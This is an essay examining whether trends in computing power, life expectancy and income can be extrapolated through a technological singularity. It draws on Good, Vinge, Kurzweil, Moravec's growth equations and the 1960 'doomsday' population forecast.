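# Do exponential trends in technology, life expectancy and income continue through a singularity?

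## Growth curves and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point or period at which machine intelligence changes the world in ways people cannot now understand or predict. Many who expect it argue from trends, mainly the falling cost of computation, but also rising life expectancy and income. The best known of them, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects the singularity in 2045.

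A forecaster might plot how much computation a fixed sum of money bought in each year of the past century, using a logarithmic vertical axis on which each step up multiplies the quantity by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. She extends the line to 2045, when she estimates that machines will outthink people, and labels that year "singularity". She then extends it further and reads off values for 2060 and 2099. She uses the line up to 2045 as evidence that the singularity will happen, but for the later values she also has to assume that the singularity won't change the trend. Whether that assumption is justified depends on the kind of curve she has, what she means by "singularity", and what she would count as the trend continuing.

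### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per period, so that its doubling time stays the same. If it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, its formula is $x(t) = 2^{t/10}$, with $t$ in years:

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

That is a constant growth rate of about 7.2% a year. On an ordinary chart the curve seems to lie flat for decades and then shoot up, and Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, emphasizes this "knee of the curve". On a logarithmic chart the curve has no knee, because it is a straight line, as steep in year 90 as in year 5. An exponential therefore has no special date. To get 2045 from one, a forecaster has to choose a separate threshold, such as an estimate of the brain's computing power, and find when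 the curve reaches it.

Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with the quantity itself. The formula $x(t) = 20/(20-t)$ also starts at 1 and also reaches 2 in year 10, but from then on each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | infinite |

In year 20 the formula divides by zero. A date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value is a finite-time singularity, and a hyperbolic curve, unlike an exponential, supplies that date by itself. On a logarithmic chart it bends upward and becomes vertical as the date approaches. No population or economy becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail somewhere before year 20, and anyone who trusts it until then should expect a change of growth law. (Quite small differences in how growth feeds on itself decide which of the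 two curves results.)

Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 and the same early doubling time, the formula is $x(t) = 100/(1 + 99 \cdot 2^{-t/10})$:

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 91.2 |

On a logarithmic chart this looks like a straight line at first, then bends over and flattens. On an ordinary chart it is an S, steepest around year 66, when the quantity passes half its ceiling. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the volume even a spacefaring civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth in anything that uses up matter or energy must eventually slow. He finds a limit on the growth of knowledge or culture less obvious.

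In year 10 all three curves are at about 2, and nobody measuring technology or income over that decade could tell them apart. By year 20 the exponential and logistic curves are both near 4, and the hyperbolic formula no longer gives a meaningful value. Real series cover longer periods, which helps, but more than one curve can still fit the past well.

### What the word has meant

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The statistician I. J. Good made a different argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design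 better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument relies on this feedback and doesn't require extrapolating from a historical growth curve.

Good suggested that the first ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, though he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative. He would not speculate about the machines after it, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

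Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this prediction horizon when they tried to extrapolate and met "an opaque wall across the future". He did not count fast progress alone as a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge explained that he took the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a place at which some regularity fails and nothing need become infinite, and from physics, where it is a place at which the rules change. He now described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable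 than before", a much weaker claim than opacity and an important difference for anyone extrapolating trends.

Kurzweil again defines the Singularity by pace, as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He explains the mathematical term with the function $1/x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, but says that technology's growth rates will stay finite and that the change will only look like a break in history to people with unenhanced brains. Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), which answers the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of the book, compares the Singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult but not impossible to see past. Kurzweil looks past it himself, predicting that by the end of the century the nonbiological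 part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

So Good, Vinge and Kurzweil would each give the forecaster different advice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorts the discussion into three schools: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), Event Horizon (Vinge) and Intelligence Explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims, which support one another, are that technological change feeds on itself, that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange, and that such minds will improve themselves.

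The three strong claims conflict with one another. Strong Accelerating Change is the claim that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to date future inventions fairly precisely. Strong Event Horizon is the claim that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Strong Intelligence Explosion is the claim that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who extends Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts both of the other strong claims.

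The two contradictions differ because an intelligence explosion would make her line too low, while a prediction horizon would leave her no grounds for drawing one at all. The strong claim about the horizon seems to go too far. Its example is that predicting Deep Blue's chess moves would require playing at Deep Blue's level. But a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still make a sound bet on who wins. The price of computation in 2060 is arguably more like the result of the game than like a move. If so, Vinge's horizon in its 2005 form should widen her error bars but still allow a forecast.

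Sandberg collects nine senses of the term from the literature. His own interest is in the growth models behind them, but most of them also have a consequence for a line drawn past the date:

| Sense in Sandberg's list | What happens to the forecaster's line |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | It goes on, or steepens |
| Self-improving technology | It goes on, probably more steeply |
| Intelligence explosion | It runs too low |
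| Emergence of superintelligence | Nothing follows; this names an event and no growth law |
| Prediction horizon | It has no support past the date |
| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | It may describe something that no longer exists |
| Complexity disaster, a crisis brought on by growing interconnection | It breaks, since the dynamics must change |
| Inflexion point of a logistic curve | It runs too high |
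| Infinite progress in finite time | It has no values past the date |

Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and complains that the word "singularity" has nonetheless led readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Others, including the physicist Theodore Modis, defend reading the singularity as an inflexion point, the moment when change stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is the opposite of what most people now understand by the word.

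Sandberg also doubts that records of past change can be evidence for or against the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. Such records concern a process already under way, and an explosion would be a new one. If the forecaster means an explosion, she can use her century of data to estimate roughly when the hardware might be ready. Vinge used the trend this way when he assumed steady hardware progress and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The forecaster can infer very little from the same data about the years after the event.

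### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his extrapolation of exponential trends on a general claim about evolution. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces more capable methods, which are then used to create the next stage. This positive feedback makes progress speed up exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, drives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, and then another method takes over. Success also attracts money, which adds what Kurzweil calls a second level of exponential growth. The percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, and the result is double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. On a logarithmic chart, this growth is a curve bending upward rather than a straight line. Kurzweil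 expects the fastest growth in information technologies. In 2005, he estimated that their price-performance, speed, capacity and bandwidth doubled about every year, while the general rate of technical innovation doubled every ten years. In his account, the law holds until machine intelligence is using nearly all the matter and energy in our part of the universe for computation.

Because the law is restricted to information technology, its implications for health and wealth depend on what counts as information technology, and Kurzweil has widened the category. *The Singularity Is Near* describes biotechnology as changing the "information processes underlying our biology", which brings in medicine. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he writes that nanotechnology "itself is an information technology" and expects solar panels built with it to meet all the world's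 energy needs within 20 years. A category this wide makes the law hard to test, because a defender can always say that a slowly improving industry has not yet become an information technology.

### What it takes for a trend to continue

People who say that a trend will continue may mean that it continues in direction, in rate or in meaning. A trend continues in direction if the quantity keeps rising. This condition is weak enough that an intelligence explosion meets it and so does the logistic curve above, both in year 100 and in year 1,000, when the gains are too small to measure. A forecast that claims only that a quantity will still be rising in 2099 can therefore be correct without providing any useful information about that year.

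A trend continues in rate if the quantity keeps the same percentage growth rate or, for curves that are not exponential, the same growth law. This is called trend continuity, and it must hold fairly precisely for a forecaster to read a number off a chart, because two lines that look like modest variations on the same trend can give very different results. Over the 54 years from 2045 to 2099, a quantity that doubles every year grows about 18 quadrillion-fold. If it doubles every eighteen months instead, it grows about 69 billion-fold, which is smaller by a factor of 262,144.

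A trend keeps its meaning if its measure still measures the same thing, but it can lose that meaning while the line stays straight. Moore's law began with the optimal cost of manufacturing chips. Tuomi recounts in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people then extended it to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Gordon Moore's assumptions.

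A singularity could do the same to other measures, and more abruptly. Life expectancy and income per person both require a count of people. Kurzweil expects no distinction between human and machine after the Singularity, and describes a million machines that join to become one and then separate again. Vinge also expects minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves. Statisticians could keep using the old formulas, but it is hard to see what they would enter as the number of people. Computation per dollar doesn't require a count of people, but it must be corrected for inflation, which requires a stable idea of what a dollar buys.

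## Whether a singularity breaks the trends by definition: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Between 1997 and 2003, Kurzweil and Vinge corresponded about these growth curves with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kurzweil later published the exchange on his website as *Singularity Math Trialogue*. Moravec argued that the curves record progress at a human pace and all become obsolete once AI drives its own progress. Kurzweil answered that humans could not keep making changes as fast as the curves require, so the singularity allows the curves to continue.

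Both men expect machines to take over the research. They disagree about how this would affect the growth rate, which depends on how much more research a faster computer does. Moravec tried to settle the disagreement with a few short equations.

### From steady progress to an infinite value

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) relates the world's knowledge $W$ to computing power $V$. He assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, so that in convenient units $V = e^W$. He reasons that the gains from independent innovations multiply. Together, a sorting method that halves the necessary computation, a processor design that gets twice the work from each gate, and a circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space make a machine eight times better.

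Suppose that a constant number of people do research at a steady pace. Then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1, \qquad W = t, \qquad V = e^t.$$

Knowledge grows in a straight line and computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Now suppose that computers do all the research and add knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = V = e^W.$$

Dividing by $e^W$ and integrating gives $e^{-W} = -t$, if the clock starts at a suitable moment, and therefore

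$$V = -\frac{1}{t}.$$

Time here is negative and runs up to zero. Computing power is 1 at $t = -1$, 2 at $t = -1/2$, 4 at $t = -1/4$ and infinite at $t = 0$. This case differs from the first only in who does the research, but that difference turns the exponential into a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity.

Moravec thought a mixture most realistic, in which people keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then $dW/dt = 1 + V$, and the solution is $V = 1/(e^{-t} - 1)$. This is easiest to read if one measures the remaining time in doublings of the old, human-only curve:

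| Old doubling times left before the infinite value | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far computing power is above the human-only exponential | 0.8% | 3% | 14% | 33% | 100% |

If computing power initially doubled every two years, then ten years before the singularity it is only 3% above the old exponential trend. Computers don't add as much knowledge as people do until two years before the singularity. Even a forecaster with very good data would therefore get little warning.

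The basic model in Kendiukhov (2020), *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives no warning of a singularity. Humans do all the research until AI equals them, and then AI does all of it, so growth is exactly exponential up to the handover. If performance had been doubling every 18 months, the formula reaches infinity about 2.2 years after the handover. Kendiukhov points out that the exponential trends of recent decades are fully consistent with this. In practice the handover would probably be gradual, and then a forecaster could look for a curve that starts to bend upward on a logarithmic chart before machines match people.

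### Which feedback gives an infinity

Moravec conceded that $V = e^W$ was "surely too optimistic", since a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He then tried weaker formulas. The infinity remained with $V = e^{\sqrt{W}}$ but disappeared with $V = W$, which gave only exponential growth. It returned with $V = W^2$, which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

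Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary with a single growing quantity $x$ that starts at 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{(n+1)/n}.$$

An exponent of exactly 1 would give an exponential. Here the exponent is slightly more than 1, and the larger $n$ is, the smaller the excess. Dividing by the right-hand side and integrating gives $x^{-1/n} = 1 - t/n$, so that

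$$x(t) = \left(\frac{n}{n-t}\right)^n,$$

which is infinite at $t = n$. Raising $n$ postpones the infinity but never removes it. Only in the limit, as $n$ itself goes to infinity, does the formula become $e^t$.

There is still room between the exponential and this family of curves. Moravec next tried a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of the quantity:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 + \ln x).$$

Writing $y$ for $\ln x$ turns this into $dy/dt = 1 + y$. The solution is $y = e^t - 1$, so $x = e^{e^t - 1}$. This double exponential grows enormously fast but is finite at every date. Squaring the bracket changes the solution to $x = e^{t/(1-t)}$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$.

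In Moravec's first model, the logarithm means that computers add knowledge in proportion to the logarithm of their power, so doubling a machine's speed adds a fixed amount to its research output instead of doubling it. Vinge had imagined something similar in 1998, when he asked what analysts in 2050 might say if superhuman machines had never arrived. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Vinge didn't claim that this was true. In Moravec's equations, however, even feedback this weak produces faster-than-exponential growth.

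To show how well a forecaster could tell these curves apart, the table compares an exponential with two curves that have very weak feedback. The double exponential has a growth rate of $1 + 0.01 \ln x$, and the hyperbolic curve has a growth rate of $x^{0.01}$, which is Moravec's formula with $n = 100$.

| Time $t$ | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.72 | 148.4 | 22,000 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | $3 \times 10^{43}$ |
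| Double exponential | 2.73 | 168.5 | 36,900 | $1 \times 10^{28}$ | $4 \times 10^{74}$ |
| Hyperbolic | 2.73 | 168.9 | 37,600 | $1 \times 10^{30}$ | infinite |

At $t = 5$ the hyperbolic curve has grown 169-fold and is about 14% above the exponential. If the quantity doubles every two years at first, this point comes after 14 years of data, and the hyperbolic curve is about four and a half months ahead of the exponential. The double exponential and the hyperbolic curve are only 0.2% apart. Nobody could distinguish those two using the prices of old computers, even though the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite about 289 years after the start and the double exponential always stays finite.

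A curve that becomes infinite at a finite time can also grow slowly before then. By $t = 5$, Moravec's double exponential with full-strength feedback has passed $10^{64}$, while the hyperbolic curve in the table has reached only 169. The strength of the feedback matters far more to a forecast for a particular year than whether the formula eventually fails.

So the record up to now can't decide between Moravec and Kurzweil. Kurzweil's answer does contain a reasonable idea, which is that each doubling may be harder to achieve than the last. In that case a constant growth rate needs ever more research, human researchers eventually run out, and machines could supply the shortfall. But the line stays straight only if machine research grows just as fast as the difficulty does. If it grows faster, the line bends upward, and if it grows more slowly, the line bends down. Kurzweil's argument explains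 how the old rate might be exceeded or at least maintained, and gives no reason for the two to balance. (They need not balance if he only means that the double exponential goes on, but then the feedback in his formula has to have the right strength for machine researchers as well as human ones.)

His other statements suggest that he expects the line to bend upward. In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that the process that creates intelligence "will go into hyper drive" once people can model human intelligence and run it on much faster hardware. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his 2024 book's prediction that AI development without humans in the loop "will unlock stunning rates of progress", which is close to what Moravec had told him.

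The trends could also bend downward. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that if each generation of an AI system improves on the last by only half as much as the previous generation did, the system can keep improving itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he considers this pattern common, because AI systems have typically made easy gains at first and then run into great difficulty.

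### The definitional critique

Some critics think that no equations are necessary, because the word "singularity" already rules out the line. Their argument has two premises:

1. A singularity is a point past which nobody can forecast anything.
2. A trend line drawn past that point is a forecast.

It follows that nobody can consistently expect a singularity and also extend a trend past it. The argument is valid. One could dispute the second premise by labelling the extended line "what would happen if nothing changed", but a forecaster who does so is no longer predicting what will happen, and Kurzweil doesn't label his figures for the end of the century this way. The problem is the first premise, which few people who use the word "singularity" would now accept.

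The premise comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, which describes an opaque wall across the future. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about the idea. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge found that they most often criticised his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept capable people from thinking past a certain point.

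Vinge partly conceded. He was confident only that progress would become less knowable, a milder claim that he repeated in 2005. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. For example, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, in which case the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

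Vinge used "singularity" to mean a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. With this definition in the first premise, the argument no longer shows that forecasting is impossible. It still counts against the trend line, since a straight line on a logarithmic chart is about as smooth and simple as a model can be. On Vinge's terms, a forecaster may try to say something about 2060, but she shouldn't do it by extending a straight line from data collected before the singularity.

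In the same replies, Vinge recalled suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that humans can state, and whose success they can objectively measure, might be attainable. Cheaper computation and longer life are both such goals, so his suggestion implies that progress on them might continue, but not how fast. Vinge conceded that a fellow commentator, Michael Nielsen, had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

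Other definitions don't include unpredictability. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion. Under this definition, the first premise is false. Moravec's objection to the trend line still applies, but it is about how fast machines improve one another, which a definition can't settle.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter uses the strictest definition of a singularity, an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. The critique is then correct for that quantity, because a formula that divides by zero in 2045 has no meaningful value for 2046. Other quantities might remain predictable. Hutter also thinks the laws of physics probably prevent any true infinity, so on his definition the event that would make the critique correct is unlikely to happen.

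Kurzweil rejects the first premise. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that he uses the term "as a metaphor" for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence, and that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. He also distinguishes quantities from events. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he accepts that nobody can reliably predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares this to a gas, where the path of one molecule is essentially unpredictable but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very reliably.

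This is a good reply to the definitional critique, but if "Singularity" means only that the future is hard to comprehend, its arrival doesn't support Kurzweil's trend line, and he has to justify the line in some other way. The gas analogy doesn't do this. A gas behaves predictably in bulk because its molecules keep obeying the same laws, and if it gets hot enough for them to break apart, the simple gas laws stop working. Replacing human researchers with much faster machines could well be a change like that. Averaging over many projects removes the uncertainty about which one succeeds, but it doesn't make the overall pace predictable if they all speed up together.

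It also seems wrong to look for one date at which forecasting ends. The online essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* points out that people can predict some things for only a few seconds and others for billions of years. Superhuman machines might make politics unpredictable within weeks while leaving the orbits of the planets as predictable as before. The predictability of computing power per dollar would fall somewhere between the two, and working out where requires knowledge of computing, because it doesn't follow from any definition of "singularity".

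### The objection that an exponential has no special point

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues against Kurzweil that an exponential curve contains no singularity, whereas the definitional critique assumes that a singularity destroys the curve. His essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, includes a demonstration by Philip Winston. On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge. Extending the chart by ten years flattens that part, and a new vertical part appears at the new edge. If a quantity doubles every ten years, its value in year 60 is at the top of a chart that ends that year, but only 6% of the way up a chart that ends in year 100. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "a phantom" that people at any time would see just ahead of them.

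Walsh likewise objects that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which has no finite-time singularity. He adds that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

A change of scale can also create an infinity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose strength $I$ rises steadily until it reaches perfect play at $I = 1$. If strength is measured by $1/(1-I)$ instead, it becomes infinite on the day the program plays perfectly, although its play has improved only a little since the day before. This is a serious problem for any curve of "intelligence", which has no agreed unit, but less of a problem for computations per second per dollar.

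Kurzweil replied to Kelly that an exponential does look the same everywhere mathematically, but its consequences differ. In his example, the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and later the internet itself each went through three doublings. The Arpanet's growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 interested a few thousand scientists, while the internet's growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed the world.

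That answers Kelly, but only by bringing in a threshold from outside the curve. For AI, Kurzweil's threshold is the computation needed to reproduce the functions of the human brain, which he put at between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ calculations per second. Those estimates differ by a factor of 100, or nearly seven years at one doubling a year, which is tolerable for a forecast made decades ahead. Walsh doubts that human intelligence is a threshold at all, because it is a spread of abilities, and he sees no reason why passing the average person, or the smartest one, should set off runaway growth. Kelly raises a similar doubt, that a mind may be able to build another mind but not one substantially smarter than itself.

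Kelly's objection and the definitional critique can't both count against the same forecast. If a singularity is just a high point on a smooth exponential, it doesn't break the trend. A break would have to come from some process that the exponential leaves out, such as Moravec's feedback from computers to research. Kurzweil can avoid either criticism on its own, but he has to say which kind of singularity he means.

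### One law on two clocks

An argument that Hutter takes from Yudkowsky and traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how Moravec and Kurzweil can each be right. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it. Then AIs as capable as humans take over the research and run on the computers they improve. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but these are now years as the AIs experience them.

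The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines now think twice as fast and get through their next two years of work in one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

| Doublings completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Years on the machines' clock | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
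| Calendar years | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.996 |

After ten doublings, less than a day and a half of calendar time remains before the four years are up, and infinitely many doublings still have to fit into it. Measured in the machines' own time, speed keeps doubling every two years, as it did before, and does so forever. In calendar time, the speed at each doubling is $4/(4-t)$, a hyperbola. (If the machines benefit from each improvement immediately, instead of at the end of a doubling, the four years shrink to about 2.9.) Hutter remarks that Moore's law in a sense "predicts its own break-down", through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

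Hutter writes that if a simulated world and all its inhabitants speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside universe seems to slow down and finally stop. People outside can keep records for a while and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually they can measure only coarse physical properties of the machines, and Hutter doubts that they would still recognise what they see as intelligence.

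So if Kurzweil's law stays the same through the singularity in the researchers' time, it breaks in calendar time, which his forecasts use. His charts plot computing power against calendar years, he gives calendar dates for the Singularity and its consequences, and he told Kelly that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can validly be extended only if the time axis is linear.

The infinity depends on every part of the work speeding up, including the factories, which Hutter does expect to accelerate. Suppose instead that designing a faster computer takes the first researchers 18 months, building it takes another six, and only the design work gets faster. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching six months but never falling below that. The formula no longer fails at any date, and growth settles into a new exponential about four times as fast as the old one.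 Ten years after the machines take over, speed has doubled 14 times, compared with five on the old trend.

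## The 1960 population forecast that fell due on 13 November 2026

One forecast of a finite-time singularity has already reached its date. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, a physicist, was also a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the population is about 8.3 billion and that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead.

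The forecast had better evidence behind it than most. Its curve fitted population estimates covering nearly 2,000 years, and it predicted the world's population well for about three decades after 1960.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. If growth per head falls steadily as a population grows, the population follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes do. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted this for creatures that can only compete with one another. But they argued that people can also communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole plays a "two-person game with nature as its opponent". A bigger coalition may protect and feed its members better, so growth per head could rise with population.

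They wrote growth per head as $a_0 N^{1/k}$, where $N$ is the population and $a_0$ and $k$ are constants. The population then follows

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}, \qquad N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k},$$

where $K$ is another constant and $t_0$ is the date of the infinity, which they called "doomsday". (Moravec's 2003 equation for the technological singularity has the same form, with $n$ in place of $k$.) To estimate the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

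$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The typical gap between the curve and the data, measured as the root mean square deviation, was 7%. The forecast date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

Because $k$ is so close to 1, the population multiplied by the number of years left is always roughly 180 billion. Each time the remaining years halve, the population doubles, so the doubling time is about half the time left. That means 34 years in 1960 and eleven months at the start of 2025. (The paper prints a coefficient of 0.445, but its general formula for the doubling time, $(1 - 2^{-1/k})(t_0 - t)$, gives 0.50 when $k = 0.99$.)

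Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of 5.5 years makes that precision meaningless. Even if we move the date of infinite population to 2032, the end of that margin, and keep the other constants, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

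### How much the fit showed

Von Foerster and his co-authors also described a rough test of their method on past data. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used their equation and the population evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

These errors are measured against the paper's own date of 2026, which was still a forecast. They show that the estimated date was fairly stable as data accumulated, but a stable estimate can be wrong. The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because each ruler was closer to 2026 than the last. As a share of the time then remaining, the error was about 24% for Charlemagne, about 25% for Elizabeth and 14% for Napoleon.

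The date also depended on the exponent. The interactive web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers try other exponents, and a curve with $k = 1.17$ and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. So the 5.5 years understate the uncertainty, even for someone who accepts this family of curves.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges that its formula fails in the distant past. Extended backwards, the formula puts "Adam", the moment when the population was 1, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning that far back. Nobody had a similar test for how far into the future the formula would hold.

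Later data make even the 2,000-year fit look weaker. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) plots one divided by the population, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. On this chart, a hyperbola is a straight line that falls to zero at its singularity. He finds a line that reaches zero in 2030, close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960, but the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, the population grew much more slowly. For the year 1, his curve gives about 190 million people, twice as many as the 1960 formula. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

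That supports the verdict of Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who reviewed the forecast in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (*Science*, October 2026). He calls the forecast "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", as quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). If Yakovenko is right, those circumstances lasted three centuries, so people living in them could easily have thought they were permanent.

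### Three decades of good forecasts

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. They objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Even doubling in nine months would require every woman and girl to have twins. The formula's doubling time fell below nine months in May 2025. Slashdot's extract also quotes Harold Dorn, a public health expert, who predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

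Dorn's own forecast failed first. The table gives populations in billions, with an exponential for comparison:

| Start of year | 1960 | 1975 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 formula | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 26.6 | 96 |
| Actual population | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Growth of 1.9% a year from 1960 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 10.2 |

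For thirty years the formula's main fault was that its forecasts were slightly too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups from *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The population was about a tenth above the formula's forecast in 1975 and 7% above it in 1987. Conventional demographic forecasts also repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), which reports on Birchenall's article. Judged by recent record, the hyperbola would therefore have been the method to choose in 1975.

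People disagree about when the forecast failed. According to TechSpot, the model tracked the population closely until the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994, but concludes that data up to 2010 no longer support the model.

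Most of the disagreement disappears if one separates the size of the population from its growth rate. The formula requires growth to speed up from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and had fallen below the formula's rate by the mid-1970s. But the population had started above the curve, so the curve took almost two more decades to catch up. The two totals therefore agreed almost perfectly around 1993, shortly before the forecast went badly wrong. The error was visible in the growth rate some twenty years before it was visible in the total.

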